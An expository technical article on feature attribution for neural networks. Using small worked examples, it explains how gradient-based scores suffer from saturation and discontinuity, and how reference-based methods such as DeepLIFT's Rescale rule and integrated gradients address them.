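# Gradient saturation and discontinuity in attribution, and how differences from a reference avoid them

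## Dividing a network's output among its inputs

Feature attribution explains a single output of a model by dividing it among the inputs. For example, a neural network may turn the many thousands of pixel values in a medical scan into one number, the score for some disease. An attribution of that output gives each pixel its own score, which shows a doctor how much the pixel contributed. Inputs with positive scores raised the output, and those with negative scores lowered it. Attributions for images are usually shown as a heat map in two colours.

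Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such scores, and the results often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Some of the conflict arises because many methods use only the slope of the output at the actual input. That slope can be zero for an input that matters, or can change abruptly when the input hardly moves. Some later methods compare the network's behaviour on the actual input with its behaviour on a second, neutral input, called the reference. This avoids both problems in many cases, but not all.

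### Units, slopes and products

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. With inputs 3 and 2, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 − 1 = 3. The unit then applies a fixed function to the sum. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns a sum z into max(0, z), so positive sums stay the same and negative ones become 0. The sum of 3 stays 3, while inputs of 1 and 2 give a sum of −1 and an output of 0. The bias sets the threshold, so here the weighted inputs must add up to more than 1 for the unit to output anything above 0. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5, 3 about 0.95 and 6 about 0.998. The function's output, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to units in the next layer, and so on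 up to the network's output.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes a little and the others stay fixed. In the ReLU example, raising the first input from 3 to 3.01 raises the output from 3 to 3.02, so its slope is 2; the slope for the second input is −1. One backward pass through a network gives the slopes for all inputs, however many there are. The alternative of removing inputs and measuring how the output changes needs a separate run for every pixel or patch, which can take hours for a single image, according to *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). This difference in speed explains much of the gradient's popularity.

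Gradient-times-input multiplies each slope by the value of its input. In the example, the products are 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 2 = −2. Each product estimates how much the output changes as that input goes from zero to its current value, assuming the slope stays constant. In a linear model, which is a unit without the ReLU or sigmoid at its end, the slopes are the weights and are the same everywhere, so the estimate is exact.

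Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, and the products of inputs and slopes then add up exactly to the output, however deep the network and even though the network is nonlinear. Biases break this equality. In the example above, the products add up to 4 but the output is 3. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, restore it by also giving the bias a share, equal to its value times the slope of the output with respect to it, so that here 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. They prove that the same holds for a whole ReLU network when all its biases are included. They also observe that even a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, the weights and the bias, so a list of D scores has no separate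 score for the bias.

### Where the next dollar earns more, and where the total came from

Slopes and products can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, and both rankings can be right. Ancona and colleagues show this with two investments, x₁ and x₂, and a linear forecast of the capital C that they will have produced after ten years:

C = 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂

The slopes are 1.05 and 10. An investor with one more dollar should put it into the second investment, where it returns almost ten times as much, regardless of the sums already invested. If x₁ is 100,000 dollars and x₂ is 1,000 dollars, the capital comes to 115,000 dollars. The first investment contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 of this and the second 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, so most of the capital came from the first. (The paper gives the second share as 1,000, a misprint, since its total is 115,000.)

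| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.05 | 10 |
| Amount invested | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the final capital | 105,000 | 10,000 |

Montavon and colleagues make the same distinction for a network that detects cars. Slopes address the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while shares address what makes it a car. "Slope" and "share" are safer terms than "local" and "global", because papers use "local" differently. Ancona and colleagues, like Srinivas and Fleuret, call slopes "local" and shares "global" attributions, but Sarpong and Commey call any attribution of a single prediction local.

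In a linear model, an input's share of the output is its slope times its amount. In a nonlinear network, the slope at the actual input describes only how the output responds to small changes around that input. A share depends on the whole range between the input being absent and present, and the output may respond quite differently elsewhere in that range. Gradient-times-input uses the local slope to calculate the effect of the whole change.

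### The reference and completeness

The absence of an input needs a definition. Setting a pixel to zero doesn't clearly make it absent, since zero is black, and black is a colour. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that when people blame an event on a cause, they at least implicitly consider what would have happened without it. They therefore define an attribution relative to a second input that represents absence, called the reference or, in many papers, the baseline. For object recognition, they propose a black image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing the reference using knowledge of the subject, guided by the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they use an image of zeros because the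 background of those images consists of zeros. They also note that gradient-times-input implicitly uses a reference in which every input is zero.

With a reference r, an input's share in a linear model is its slope times its difference from the reference. Suppose a fund charges a flat fee of 500 dollars, which adds a bias of −500 to the formula for C. With no investment as the reference, the capital rises from −500 to 114,500. The difference is still 115,000 and the shares are still 105,000 and 10,000, because the fee is present on both sides and cancels. This removes the surplus parameter that Srinivas and Fleuret had counted. Now suppose the investor compares the present position with an earlier plan to put 90,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The capital is higher by 10,500, and the first investment's share is all of it, since the amount in the second is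 the same in both plans. Both divisions are correct, because each is relative to its own reference.

Each of these divisions has a property that goes by the name of completeness. The attributions A₁ to Aₙ add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = f(x) − f(r)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. In the theory of cooperative games, where players divide a joint payoff, it is called efficiency. Gradient-times-input violates it even for the simple ReLU unit above. With a reference of zeros, the unit's sum is −1 and its output is 0, so the difference to explain is 3, but the products add up to 4.

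Completeness alone is a weak guarantee. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a counterexample, illustrated here with simple numbers. If the weighted inputs are 6 and −2 and there is no bias, the output is 4. Dividing the output in proportion to the inputs' absolute sizes, 6 and 2, gives shares of 3 and 1. These add up to 4, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

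Adding conditions to completeness narrows the choice of method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) adds two: an input that never affects the output gets zero, and the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. For a linear model, the only method that meets all three conditions is slope times difference from the reference. For a smooth curved model, under an additional continuity condition, a method that meets them can differ from that product by at most an amount that grows with the model's greatest curvature. This bound is too loose to be useful for ReLU networks, because a ReLU has a sharp corner and any smooth curve that follows it closely must have very large curvature there. Still, the result correctly identifies curvature as the source of the disagreement between methods. Consistent with this, Ancona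 and colleagues found that all the methods they compared gave equivalent results on a very shallow network that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where each word acted on the output almost independently of the others.

### From saliency maps to differences

Gradients were used to explain single decisions before the present generation of networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) took the gradient of a classifier's probability at a data point and called it an explanation vector. One of their applications was drug discovery, where chemists want to know which modification would make a given compound less toxic. Gradients suit this question because it asks how the prediction changes as the compound changes. They already noted that the vector is zero wherever the probability is flat around the point.

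Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They began with a linear score, weights times pixels plus a bias, and took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. Because a deep network is far from linear, they approximated it near the given image with a linear function whose weights are the gradient. They displayed the absolute values of these weights as an image, the saliency map. They interpreted the map as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. Its values are based on slopes, and the derivation does not support the view of readers who took them as each pixel's share of the score.

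Bach and colleagues designed layer-wise relevance propagation to divide a network's output among its inputs. The method starts with the output and works backward one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions to the unit, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. The procedure does not explicitly use gradients. But *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved that for networks of ReLUs and other piecewise linear units, its basic rule, with the biases included, reduces to gradient-times-input and so has the same weaknesses.

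That 2016 paper introduced DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), which compares each unit's activation on the actual input with its activation on the reference. In the paper's opening example, a hidden ReLU has an activation of 2 on the reference and 0 on the actual input, which lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. Since the ReLU is off at the actual input, every slope there is zero, and gradient-times-input cannot explain the drop. DeepLIFT takes into account the ReLU's change from its reference activation, so it can assign a third of the drop to one input and two thirds to the other.

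Later that year, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) reported in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* that whole networks, not just single units, go flat across many inputs, so an important input feature can have a tiny gradient. They proposed also collecting gradients from scaled-down copies of the input. In 2017 this method became integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the input. DeepLIFT reached its mature form the same year, with a rule for each ReLU or sigmoid that replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the reference.

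Neither method has replaced gradient-times-input, which takes little compute. *Matryoshka attribution*, a September 2026 paper on language models, notes that researchers who study the internal workings of such models rediscovered it and renamed it attribution patching. The paper also describes it as integrated gradients with a single step. Its faults, saturation and discontinuity, therefore still matter, and Shrikumar and colleagues described both in the 2017 paper. In saturation, the output is flat around the input, so the gradient is zero or tiny even though the inputs produced the output. In a discontinuity, the attribution jumps between two inputs that are arbitrarily close, because the slope jumps. Both occur in functions of one or two inputs, where anyone can check the arithmetic and say what a sensible answer would be. The examples start with those functions and then move to trained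 networks, where no such check is possible.

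## A sum that stops rising at 1: why the gradient gives zero

A network with two inputs and one ReLU is enough to produce saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues use this one:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

For inputs of zero or more, y equals i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If each input can only be 0 or 1, the network computes a logical OR, so y is 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A diagnostic model for a disease with two signs, either of which is enough for a diagnosis, would behave in much the same way.

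Let z be the ReLU's input, 1 − i₁ − i₂, and h its output. When i₁ and i₂ are both 0, z is 1, h is 1 and y is 0. When both are 1, z is −1, h is 0 and y is 1. Since i₁ and i₂ play identical roles, a sensible attribution gives each half of the rise in y, but three common scoring methods give each 0.

The gradient of y with respect to i₁ is the product of three slopes. The slope from i₁ to z is −1. The slope from z to h is 0, because h stays at 0 when z changes slightly around −1. The slope from h to y is −1. The product is (−1) × 0 × (−1) = 0, and the gradient with respect to i₂ is 0 for the same reason. Gradient-times-input is therefore 1 × 0 = 0 for each input. Removing either input alone, by setting it to 0 while the other stays at 1, gives z = 0, h = 0 and y = 1, so the output does not change. y falls to 0 only when both inputs are removed.

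The gradient and the removal test fail for different reasons. The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, and near (1, 1) tiny changes have no effect on y. Removal sets one input to 0, but the other input is enough to keep y at 1. With both inputs at 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the gradient is still 0, but removing one input lowers y from 1 to 0.6. Each input then scores 0.4, and the two scores add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

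### The Rescale rule

The multiplier, DeepLIFT's substitute for a slope, is a contribution to a change in output divided by the change in input. In a weighted sum, the multiplier of an input is its weight. A ReLU or a sigmoid has only one input, so completeness leaves no choice: that input must receive the whole change in output. The Rescale rule therefore sets the multiplier of a function f to

m = (f(x) − f(r)) / (x − r)

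where x is the function's input on the actual example and r is its input on the reference. For the capped sum, take (0, 0) as the reference. On the way to (1, 1), z goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and h goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is −1 / −2 = 1/2, where the slope was 0. The weights on either side are both −1, so the multiplier from each input to y is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Each input changed by 1, so each gets 0.5, and the total is 1. (In one passage of the paper, the zero slope is between h and y. That slope is −1, and the zero is between the inputs and h, as another passage correctly has it.)

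| Inputs | y | Gradient-times-input | Removing one input | Rescale rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 each | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1 | 0 each | 0.4 each | 0.5 each |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |

Below the cap, the network is linear and all three methods agree. When an input is very close to its reference value, the formula for the multiplier divides one tiny number by another, which can cause numerical errors. Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient in that case, since the multiplier approaches it.

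The Rescale rule divides the rise in y between the inputs in proportion to their effects on z. With inputs of 3 and 1, z goes from 1 to −3 and the multiplier is 1/4, so the inputs get 0.75 and 0.25. But either input alone would have raised y to 1, which is an argument for equal shares. The Shapley value, an input's average effect when inputs are switched on in every possible order, gives each input 0.5 because whichever comes first produces the whole rise.

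A reference also cannot help when the network's output is constant all the way from the reference to the actual input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) takes the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero although larger inputs would switch the unit on, and warns that integrated gradients can also give zero in such regions. If the reference is also (0, 0), zero is the correct attribution for each input, since there is no difference in output to divide. Someone who wants to know why the unit is off needs a reference that turns it on. With (2, 2) as the reference, the output falls from 2 to 0, and the Rescale rule gives each input −1.

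### The Sensitivity(a) axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the complaint about zeros into a requirement for attribution methods, which they call Sensitivity(a). If the input and the reference differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Their counterexample to the gradient is the capped sum with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

With a reference of 0 and an input of 2, f rises from 0 to 1. But f is flat above x = 1, so its gradient at 2 is 0, which violates Sensitivity(a). The Rescale rule again gives a multiplier of 1/2, so the change of 2 in the input gets an attribution of 1. Any method with completeness satisfies Sensitivity(a), because when only one feature differs, the whole difference in output is attributed to that feature.

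A method can satisfy Sensitivity(a) without satisfying completeness. Removing one input at a time satisfies Sensitivity(a) because, if only one feature differs from the reference, resetting it reproduces the reference, and its score is the full difference in output. But the same procedure gives both inputs a score of 0 on the capped sum at (1, 1), where the axiom doesn't apply because two features differ. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom and still give a score of 0 to every input that another input can replace, which is a reason to require completeness as well.

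Sundararajan and colleagues point out that methods that fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around the input can have a related problem, because the points they sample may all lie in the flat part.

### A sigmoid at 10

A sigmoid's slope approaches zero without reaching it, whereas a ReLU is exactly flat on one side. The sigmoid's slope is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), where σ(x) is its output. At x = 10, the output is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.000045, so gradient-times-input gives about 0.00045. The output at a reference of 0 is 0.5, so the true change is about 0.49995, roughly 1,100 times the estimate. The Rescale rule uses a multiplier of 0.49995 / 10 = 0.049995, which gives the true change when multiplied by the input difference of 10.

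| x | Slope | Gradient-times-input | Change from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.49995 |

Gradient-times-input rises at first and then falls towards zero, so beyond about x = 1.5 a stronger input gets a lower score. The gradient still satisfies Sensitivity(a) here, because 0.00045 is not zero, but it fails Completeness.

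A saturated sigmoid can still be important to a network's output. In the 2016 version of their paper, Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and use sigmoids and similar functions as gates to control what they keep in memory. A gate that is fully open or fully closed has a slope near zero, but its setting can strongly affect the output.

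### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, does worse than the gradient itself on the capped sum. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* to get sharper pictures of the image patterns that activate a given unit. An ordinary backward pass stops at a ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also stops at a ReLU if the signal coming back from the output is negative, since such a signal belongs to a unit that lowers the activation being pictured. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient.

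At (1, 1), both conditions stop the signal. The ReLU is off, and the signal reaching it is −1 because y = 1 − h. The second condition gives a wrong result even without saturation. With both inputs at 0.3, the ReLU is on and the ordinary gradient correctly gives each input a slope of 1, but guided backpropagation still gives 0 because the signal reaching the ReLU is still −1. The inputs raise y by reducing the output of a unit that lowers it, and guided backpropagation sets every contribution of this kind to zero.

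Guided backpropagation can also miss inputs that lower the output. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a small network in which one input reduces the output over a range of values, yet guided backpropagation gives that input zero everywhere. Sarpong and Commey report that, in tests on image classifiers, replacing the trained weights with random ones leaves the method's heat maps looking much the same. A sharp heat map from guided backpropagation is therefore weak evidence of what a network has used.

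### Which output to explain

When the final output is saturated, completeness has a side effect, which Shrikumar and colleagues describe for a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ with zeros as the reference. The output is 0.5 on the reference and can never exceed 1, so the attributions can add up to 0.5 at most. With inputs of 50 and 0, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. With inputs of 100 and 100, each gets 0.25, so the first input's score halves even though the input doubles. (The text gives the output in the second case as "very close to 0", a misprint for 1.) The 2016 version has a cleaner comparison, in which the first input stays at 100 and its score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 only because the second input rises from 0 to 100.

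Giving each input 0.25 is a correct division of the probability. The scores mislead only when someone compares them across examples and reads a lower score as weaker evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute attributions for the logit, the value that goes into the sigmoid. For an output probability p, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Here it is x₁ + x₂, so the attributions are 50 and 0 in the first case and 100 and 100 in the second.

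The same compression affects current models. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audits language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In one medical triage illustration, a note contains two warning signs, each sufficient for an urgent rating. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay also instructed the models to rate a routine note as needing immediate care if it contained any one of two or three code words. Estimates of how pairs of words interact recovered these OR rules in 89.3 to 100 percent of cases when computed on log-odds, but in only 57.1 to 82.1 percent when computed on probabilities. For rules that required both words, the two scales worked about equally well.

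Explaining the logit has become common. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) applies integrated gradients to it to avoid the sigmoid's saturation, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses log-odds as the target for every method it compares. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues had already used the scores before the final step to generate images that a classifier would rate highly for one class. They chose these scores because a class's probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of the other classes.

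Taking the gradient of the logit avoids only the saturation caused by the final sigmoid. It doesn't help with the capped sum, which has no final sigmoid and is flat because of a hidden ReLU. The two kinds of saturation also affect a heat map differently. A final sigmoid multiplies the slopes of all inputs by the same small factor, so every score shrinks but their order stays the same. A flat hidden unit removes only the contributions that pass through it, so it can change the order.

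With more than two classes, the logits have a weakness of their own. The final step is then usually a softmax, which turns the class scores z₁ to zₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

A softmax saturates much as a sigmoid does. According to *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), the slope of a class's own score is multiplied by p(1 − p) when it contributes to the slope of the class's probability p, and this factor approaches 0 as p approaches 1. But adding the same amount t to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If t depends on the input, the slopes of the scores change even though the probabilities do not.

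Lerma and Lucas (2023) exploited this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They took a trained image classifier and added to every class score ten times the summed activations at the upper left corner of a late layer. The probabilities stayed exactly the same. Grad-CAM makes heat maps using gradients at such a layer. Its heat maps for the scores now highlighted the upper left corner for a football, a maze and a dog, while its heat maps for the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the addition, because it does not affect the error that training reduces.

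*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) recommends using probabilities in general, especially with methods that average gradients along a path, and considering the scores for methods whose gradients tend to vanish. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid most of this trade-off by subtracting an input's mean contribution to all classes from its contribution to one class. Anything that enters every score equally, as t does, is also in the mean and cancels. Delaunay's log-odds are also safe because they are calculated from the probabilities, which t cannot alter, and because they do not flatten as p approaches 1.

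Some questions are about the probability itself, for instance when a decision depends on whether it passes 0.9. *IG-Lens* (2026) argues that methods confined to logits cannot give a contribution to probability, and it uses integrated gradients to divide the change in probability exactly among a language model's layers. But scores of this kind shrink whenever a second sufficient cause is present.

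## A ReLU with a bias of -10: why the score jumps, and what that says about local explanations

The second fault, discontinuity, needs only one ReLU with one input. Shrikumar and colleagues give the unit a bias of −10:

y = ReLU(x − 10)

This formula gives the bill at a car park where the first ten hours are free and the charge then rises steadily by one dollar an hour.

| x | Output | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | Share of the bias | Rescale score, reference 0 |
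|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 | −10 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 12 | −10 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 20 | −10 | 10 |

Between 9.9 and 10.1 hours, the output rises by 0.1, but gradient-times-input jumps from 0 to 10.1 because it multiplies all 10.1 hours by the current rate of one dollar, as if no hours were free. The bias's share then works like a 10-dollar refund. Including it makes the shares add up to the output in every row, as Srinivas and Fleuret proved for ReLU networks in general. But the refund leaves the first jump in place and adds a second in the opposite direction, which a heat map has no pixel to show.

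The Rescale score equals the output throughout. Its multiplier is the output divided by x, so it grows gradually from 0 at the threshold to about 0.01 at x = 10.1, 1/6 at x = 12 and 1/2 at x = 20.

### The tangent line back to zero

The tangent is the straight line that touches the curve at the actual input x and has the same slope there. Its height at any other point t is

T(t) = f(x) + f′(x) × (t − x)

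where f′(x) is the slope. At t = 0 this gives T(0) = f(x) − f′(x) × x, so

gradient-times-input = f(x) − T(0)

The score is therefore f(x) − T(0), the output minus the tangent's value at zero. The true change from zero is f(x) − f(0), so the score is wrong by f(0) − T(0). At x = 9.9 the tangent is flat and T(0) is 0, which matches f(0). At x = 10.1 the tangent is the line t − 10, so T(0) is −10 while f(0) is 0, and the score is 10 too high. Every x above 10 has the same tangent and hence the same error. Relative to the output, the error shrinks as x grows, with the score falling from 101 times the output at x = 10.1 to twice the output at x = 20.

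The same formula explains saturation. For the capped function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the tangent is flat at a height of 1. At zero the tangent is still 1 but the function is 0, so the score is 1 too low. This score also jumps, from 0.99 at x = 0.99 to 0 at x = 1.01. Saturation and discontinuity both come from extending the local slope all the way back to zero, which makes the score too low for a unit that goes flat and too high for one that switches on late.

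Choosing a reference does not remove the jump by itself, since gradient-times-input already measures from zero. The Rescale rule uses a different line, one that joins the point at the reference to the point at the actual input, so it always gives the right value at both ends. Integrated gradients reaches the same result by averaging the slope between 0 and 12. The slope is 0 for ten twelfths of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average is 1/6 and the score is 12 × 1/6 = 2.

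For a unit with one input, a short proof shows that the Rescale score can't jump. When x differs from the reference r, the score is

S(x) = (f(x) − f(r)) / (x − r) × (x − r) = f(x) − f(r)

Since f(r) is fixed, S(x) − S(x′) = f(x) − f(x′) for any two input values, so the score changes by the same amount as the output. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so neither does the score. At x = r, where the gradient replaces the multiplier, the score is 0, which is also the limit of f(x) − f(r) as x approaches r. The same argument shows that the score is continuous for any continuous f with a single input, because that input receives the whole difference. When f has two inputs, the way the difference is divided between them can still jump, as it does when f returns the smaller of the two.

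### From one unit to a whole network

In a larger ReLU network, suppose that small changes to the input leave the same units on and the same units off. The network then only takes weighted sums of weighted sums, which reduce to a single one:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + c

All neighbouring inputs with the same pattern of active units form a linear region, where f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c. The coefficients a₁ to aₙ are the gradient, and c is the total contribution of the biases. The gradient-times-input scores therefore add up to f(x) − c.

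A ReLU network is continuous, so at the boundary with another region, where the gradient is a′ and the constant is c′, both formulas must give the same output. The total of the scores therefore changes by c − c′ as the input crosses. In the single unit, c goes from 0 to −10 and the total rises by 10. In a deeper network, a first-layer unit with bias b that affects the output with slope v adds v × b to c when it switches on, so the total jumps by −v × b. The size of the jump does not depend on how much the unit contributes to the output, which is zero at the threshold.

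Without biases, c is 0 in every region and the total never jumps, but individual scores still can. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, the tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller, builds the larger of two non-negative inputs from ReLUs without any bias:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Gradient-times-input assigns 3 to the first input and 0 to the second at (3, 2.99), but 0 and 3 at (2.99, 3). The total is 3 at both points, but all of it moves from the first input to the second.

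### A smooth unit turns the jump into a ramp

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth unit removes the corner and, strictly speaking, the jump. One such unit is a softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

y = ln(1 + e^(10(x − 10))) / 10

Its slope is sigmoid(10(x − 10)), which climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 around x = 10.

| x | Output | Slope | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
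| 9.9 | 0.031 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10.1 | 0.131 | 0.73 | 7.4 |
| 10.5 | 0.501 | 0.993 | 10.4 |

The score rises by more than 10 while the output rises by half a unit. At x = 10, the score rises about 25 times as fast as x. Replacing the factor 10 in the formula with a larger number brings the unit closer to a ReLU and makes the score rise more steeply, without limit. Continuity is therefore a weak guarantee, and the useful measure is how fast the score can change.

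### Layer-wise relevance propagation has the same jump

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the unit's output in proportion to the contributions of the input and the bias. At x = 10.1, the input contributes 10.1 and the bias contributes −10, which sum to 0.1. The input's share of the output is therefore 0.1 × 10.1 / 0.1 = 10.1, the same score that gradient-times-input gives. The two large contributions almost cancel, so dividing by their small sum inflates both.

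Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that LRP and gradient-times-input agree on ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues show why, using ε-LRP, which adds a small number ε to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If a unit with the function f receives the sum z, an input contributing w × x to z gets w × x times the ratio f(z)/z. Repeating this from layer to layer gives the same chain of products as an ordinary gradient, except that f(z)/z replaces the slope of each unit. For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient-times-input on a ReLU network, as long as ε is negligible. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases, but the proof also covers biases if each bias receives a share as an input does. A larger ε softens the jump. With ε = 0.1, the score at 10.1 drops to 0.1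 × 10.1 / 0.2 = 5.05, and the shares no longer add up to the output.

With a reference of zeros and no biases, every unit's sum on the reference is 0, so a ReLU's Rescale multiplier is also f(z)/z. In a ReLU network of this kind, all three methods give identical scores, so the Rescale rule cannot remove the jump in max(x₁, x₂). On ReLU networks with a zero reference, its advantage over gradient-times-input comes entirely from how it treats biases. Both the capped sum and the unit in this example have a bias.

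For units whose output at z = 0 is not 0, ε-LRP does worse than the gradient. With the softplus unit above and a negligible ε, it gives the input a score of about −64 at x = 9.99 and about +75 at x = 10.01, because z changes sign while the output stays near 0.07. Consistent with this, Ancona and colleagues found that on networks of sigmoid or softplus units the method concentrated its scores on a few inputs and did not produce meaningful results.

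### The demand for continuity

Are such jumps a fault at all? Montavon and colleagues treat continuity as a basic requirement. If two inputs are nearly equivalent and the network's output is continuous, the explanations should be nearly equivalent too. They measure violations by the largest value, over all pairs of inputs, of

(total change in the scores) / (distance between the inputs)

For gradient-times-input on the biased ReLU, the ratio of the change in score to the change in input has no upper limit. Between inputs of 9.9999 and 10.0001, the score changes by about 10 and the input by 0.0002, so the ratio is about 50,000, and it is higher for closer pairs on either side of 10. The ratio is at most 1 for the Rescale score. It is about 25 for gradient-times-input on the softplus unit, so a high ratio can also come from a steep but continuous change.

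They also tested a trained network by moving a handwritten 2 from left to right across the image and tracking the total score in each quarter of the image. The network's output for "2" varied relatively little. The totals for the squared gradient and gradient-times-input varied strongly, while those for deep Taylor LRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, changed reasonably smoothly. Deep Taylor LRP divides a unit's output only among the inputs that increase it. For the biased ReLU, it gives x the whole output, which is 0.1 when x is 10.1, so the score doesn't jump. The test used one network and one digit, and the three authors helped develop the method that performed best.

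A useless explanation can also be continuous, for instance if it gives every pixel the same score. The tutorial therefore adds a second requirement, selectivity, which means that removing the highest-scoring parts of the input should quickly lower the output. Deep Taylor LRP did best on this test too, for the same digit network.

Attribution scores cannot always be continuous if they must also show people how to change a model's decision about them, for example by raising a credit score. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) defines an explanation as providing recourse if moving the input in the direction of the scores achieves the desired change within the distance the person can manage. The paper proves that, for each of a wide range of such goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both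 be continuous and provide recourse wherever recourse is possible.

The function f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose someone wants to raise f by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. If x is below −0.75, only decreasing it works, so the score must be negative. If x is above 0.75, only increasing it works, so the score must be positive. Between these values, either direction works. A continuous score must therefore be 0 somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both work. Only a score that jumps from negative to positive avoids this. Where the two aims conflict, Fokkema and colleagues recommend putting recourse first and suggest that a method could list all useful directions instead of choosing one.

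This result weakens the case for continuity as a universal rule, but it does not justify the jump in the biased ReLU's score. Raising x is the only way to increase that unit's output, so a constant positive score would be continuous and point in the right direction everywhere. The gradient provides no recourse just below the threshold. At x = 9.9 it is 0, although raising x by 1 would increase the output to 0.9.

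### The case for the gradient

In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) defend the gradient as the right score for differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs, such as blood pressure or income. They start from two definitions of what makes a score faithful to a model.

The first definition concerns the sign of a score. A method is locally qualitatively faithful if, for every feature with a positive score, slightly raising the feature raises the classifier's probability and slightly lowering it lowers the probability, with the reverse for a negative score. The gradient meets this definition because, where the slope is positive, the ratio of the change in output to the change in input approaches a positive number as the changes shrink. The ratio must therefore be positive for small enough changes, so output and input move in the same direction. For the same reason,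 a faithful method can't give a score with the opposite sign to the slope. If the output never switches between rising and falling along a feature, the sign of a non-zero gradient is also right for large changes.

The definition puts no condition on scores of zero. A method that gives every feature a score of zero everywhere would satisfy it, as does the zero gradient of a saturated unit. Potyka and colleagues also define a strong version, in which a feature can score zero only if it has no effect nearby. They show with an example that no method can always satisfy this version.

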